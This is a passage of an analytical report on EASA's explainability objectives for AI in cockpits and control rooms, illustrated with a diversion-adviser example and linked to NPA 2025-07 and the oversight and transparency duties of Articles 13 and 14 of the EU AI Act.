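Companies already want approval for AI systems in cockpits and control rooms, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) can't wait for experiments to settle which explanations help. EASA (2024) published detailed advice for these companies in Issue 2 of its *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper*. The advice is expert judgement, so it needs checking against the experiments.

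EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It distinguishes "development and post-operations" explainability, for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators who want to examine the system's inner workings in detail, from "operational" explainability, for people who use the system during operations. Maintenance staff appear in both groups because some act on a diagnosis at the gate and others study past misdiagnoses.

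| Objectives | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| **For engineers, certifiers and investigators** | |
| EXP-01, EXP-02 | List who needs explanations, and what each of them needs |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document the explanation methods |
| EXP-04 | Have the system indicate its confidence in each output |
| EXP-05 to EXP-08 | Have the system check that its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within set limits, and record the results |
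| EXP-09 | Record enough data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |
| **For crews, controllers and maintenance engineers** | |
| EXP-10 | Decide what needs explaining about each output |
| EXP-11, EXP-12 | Make explanations clear, and relevant enough for users to judge the system's decision |
| EXP-13, EXP-14 | Set the level of detail, and let users change it where the system allows this |
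| EXP-15, EXP-16 | Set the timing, and offer more detail on request |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that explanations are valid |
| EXP-18, EXP-19 | Train users to handle warnings from the monitoring, and tell them in time when conditions are unsafe |

### Methods, monitoring and recordings for engineers

EASA suggests explaining single outputs with methods such as saliency maps and local approximations, the approach LIME uses. It suggests explaining the model as a whole by generating images that show what parts of the network respond to. EASA calls these methods illustrative because they apply mostly to image models. The explanations should help engineers connect inputs to outputs, detect remaining bias and confirm that the system has no unintended behaviours.

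The methods can't achieve the last of these goals. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps of ordinary X-rays didn't reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, so two hundred reassuring heatmaps can't show that a model has no shortcut. However, EASA also relies on checks of the data, training and performance, and it regards explanations as impractical until the company has used these checks to show that the model does its job.

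The monitoring called for in the objectives can also catch some faults without anyone interpreting a picture. Suppose a company trains a landing system on daylight images and declares that it works only by day. If a pilot uses it at dusk, an automatic check can warn that the images fall outside the declared conditions. The check won't expose a shortcut that the model also uses in daylight, such as recognising runways by the car parks beside them.

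EASA wants recordings so that an airline can monitor how its crews use the system, the designer can see whether conditions have drifted from those in the training data, and investigators can reconstruct an accident. The recording should start no later than the system does and preserve the order of inputs and outputs. On an aircraft, it needs a memory unit that survives a crash. Investigators may also need images of what the user did at the workstation, because the system's inputs and outputs don't show whether the user had noticed a warning.

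### What a user needs in order to judge advice

Under EXP-12, an explanation is relevant if it lets the user assess whether the system's decision is appropriate. This is close to Fok and Weld's idea of verification. EASA lists six things that an explanation might contain: the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, its reasoning and the weight of each factor, the circumstances it considered, any trade-off between cost and risk, and the sources of its data.

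Some of these meet EASA's test better than others. A pilot who sees which weather report the system used can compare it with a newer one, but has nothing to compare with a weight of 0.6 for wind. Even checkable information may not be enough under time pressure. In the 2024 drone experiment, students rejected no more wrong advice even when the display contained evidence of every error.

EXP-17 calls for valid explanations but comes with no suggested way to show that they are valid. This gap is significant because some of the practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues had assumed their explanations were faithful or had not checked. A company could at least change the factor given in an explanation and see whether the output changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag.

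EASA expects the right amount of detail to depend on the situation and on the user's expertise and trust in the system. An experienced user should need less detail than a novice, which fits the results of the Minecraft experiment. But expertise may matter less when the explanation only shows people where to look, as the factory heatmaps did.

The advice on trust is riskier. EASA suggests that people may accept less detail when they trust the system and ask for more when they distrust it. If designers set the level of detail this way, the users most likely to accept wrong advice will get the least help in noticing it. EASA (2026) recognises in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* that people may trust a system too much or too little. It would be safer to set the level of detail by how often users catch wrong advice in training.

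Offering more detail on request has a similar weakness. Experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that users may not recognise when they need it.

### Explanations before the work starts

EASA pays more attention to time than most of the research does. It expects concise explanations in time-critical situations, because a long one doesn't help someone who can't absorb it. Explanations can be longer when the workload is low.

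EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what users learn in training about how a system works. During the flight, they use this knowledge to explain the system's actions to themselves. For example, a pilot who has learned that a route planner ignores turbulence doesn't need a reminder each time it proposes a bumpy route.

Latent explainability takes no time during the decision, and Alami found in controlled experiments that training reduced blind reliance. But people can also believe a wrong explanation, as some experienced users of TREWS did. A company that relies on training should therefore test what users believe about the system, as well as check that they attended the training.

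Training also goes out of date when a system changes. EASA's current proposals reduce this problem by barring models from learning during operation, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Engineers would instead update the model through controlled, documented changes, and the airline could decide at each update whether crews need new training.

During operation, EASA wants information to come before an action that affects the conduct of the flight. It gives the example of a system that can lower the landing gear. Because this changes how the aircraft performs, the crew should be told beforehand so that they aren't startled. Information about strategy, which has later consequences, can come while the action is under way.

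Other explanations can wait until afterwards. One of EASA's examples is a time-critical situation, in which it sees "no need or benefit" in a real-time explanation. This is consistent with collision avoidance but harder to reconcile with EASA's statement that users need concise explanations when time is critical. The two statements can both be true if some critical situations leave time for a short reason and others leave none, but EASA does not specify a threshold in seconds.

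The company has to set that boundary itself, and it could use the net-gain formula to do so. In the running example, checking took 20 seconds. It would be worthwhile for the unhurried operator if it took up to 43 seconds, but for the rushed one only if it took up to one second. A company could estimate the same limit for its own system by timing crews in a simulator and counting how often they catch wrong advice. Keeping explanations short is not enough, since the ChatGPT explanations in Haduong and Smith's experiment had fewer than 50 words and still lost their benefit under a 30-second limit.

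### A diversion adviser

EASA classes AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1A, they only improve what the user perceives, and existing rules for displays are enough. At Level 1B, they help the user choose, and operational explanations become necessary. EASA's examples of Level 1B include a system that suggests where to divert a flight.

An airliner is circling because a thunderstorm has closed its destination. It has fuel for 70 minutes and must land with at least 30 minutes of fuel left. The adviser recommends airport B, 30 minutes away, although airport A is 20 minutes away. The crew can circle for ten more minutes and still reach B with the required fuel.

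Before the flight, the pilots have learned in training that the adviser compares flying time, fuel, weather and runway length, that its wind data come from hourly reports, and that it doesn't account for a sick passenger's needs. They also know how often its low-confidence advice is right, and whether the airline has set it to favour airports where the airline has ground staff.

During the decision, the screen shows "B: 30 min, 40 min fuel on landing. A: crosswind 34 knots, limit 30, report 14:00." The pilots can read this in a few seconds and ask airport A for the current wind. If it is 18 knots, the reason for rejecting A no longer applies, and they can choose the closer airport. A two-minute check still leaves them eight minutes. The runway lengths and the adviser's other comparisons are on a second page they can open.

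If smoke fills the cabin instead, the pilots need to know the nearest suitable airport and the heading to it, and can read the adviser's reasoning later. They still need to know about the crosswind at A, because it affects whether they can land there safely. A designer who removes explanations from an urgent display has to be careful not to remove facts like this too.

After landing, the pilots can go through the full comparison and correct their idea of how the adviser works. If engineers study recordings of 300 diversions and find that in 20 of them the adviser rejected an airport because of an outdated wind report, they can give it wind reports more often. After an accident, an investigator could use the recordings to establish which report the adviser had used and what the pilots saw on the screen.

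At Level 2, the adviser could also enter the new route itself, under the crew's oversight. It would then have to notify the crew before the aircraft turned.

A similar product is already in development. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes FOR-DEC AI, one of ten finalists in a competition at an EASA conference in September 2026. It helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says crews can trace its reasoning, but that doesn't show that they choose better airports.

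### From guidance to rules

None of the 19 objectives is binding in itself. EASA states that Issue 2 isn't definitive guidance, although the agency may apply parts of it to a particular certification project. Existing specifications for large aeroplanes require manufacturers to design cockpits that help prevent crew errors and help crews manage those that occur. EASA considers these specifications a valid starting point for Level 1 systems. Air traffic control had no equivalent human-factors requirement for equipment design when Issue 2 appeared.

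The first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. They cover AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation. According to AVweb, comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

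The proposal keeps both halves of the 2024 approach, at least in outline. EASA told Halldale that operational explainability is a key element, intended to help operators understand a system's limits and intervene safely. Organisations would also have to keep traceable records for investigations. But the individual objectives have been changing. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* show EASA moving material on interaction with AI from the ethics objectives to the explainability objectives, and moving overreliance to human factors. Companies therefore can't rely on EXP-01 to EXP-19 as a checklist for the coming rules.

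The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems whose decision-making nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for aircraft and air traffic control. This objection is most convincing as a demand for development explainability, since pilots can't follow the logic of ACAS X in flight, but engineers can examine it beforehand.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to more AI techniques and to Level 3 systems, which have full authority to act. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that the draft keeps the division between operational and development explainability and, like Issue 2, isn't binding. Under one arrangement in the draft, a remote supervisor steps in only when the system raises an alert. The supervisor would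 need the explanation most at that moment, but might have only seconds to read it and understand an unfamiliar situation.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems in many fields. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and the arrangements for human oversight. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that explains its output.

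Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system while it runs must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Awareness is a modest protection, since a warning alone didn't lead people to reject the faulty model in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues.

Articles 13 and 14 group people differently than EASA does. A hospital is a deployer, and the nurse who responds to its alerts may be the overseer, but neither is an engineer in the sense used here. Good instructions can reach the hospital's managers without reaching the nurse, so Article 14 matters more to her. Neither article limits how long an explanation may take to read or requires a reason beside every alert. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI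 Act* (2025), a think-tank paper, identifies open questions about applying Article 13.

The duties don't apply yet. According to Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026), they are postponed to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, in areas such as critical infrastructure and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in safety components of products that other EU laws cover. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *The National Law Review*.

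The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation to bring them into aviation rules. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements, so its final rules will mainly determine what a pilot or controller sees. If these rules drop the timing objective, a company could meet the general transparency requirement with an explanation that pilots and controllers don't have time to read.
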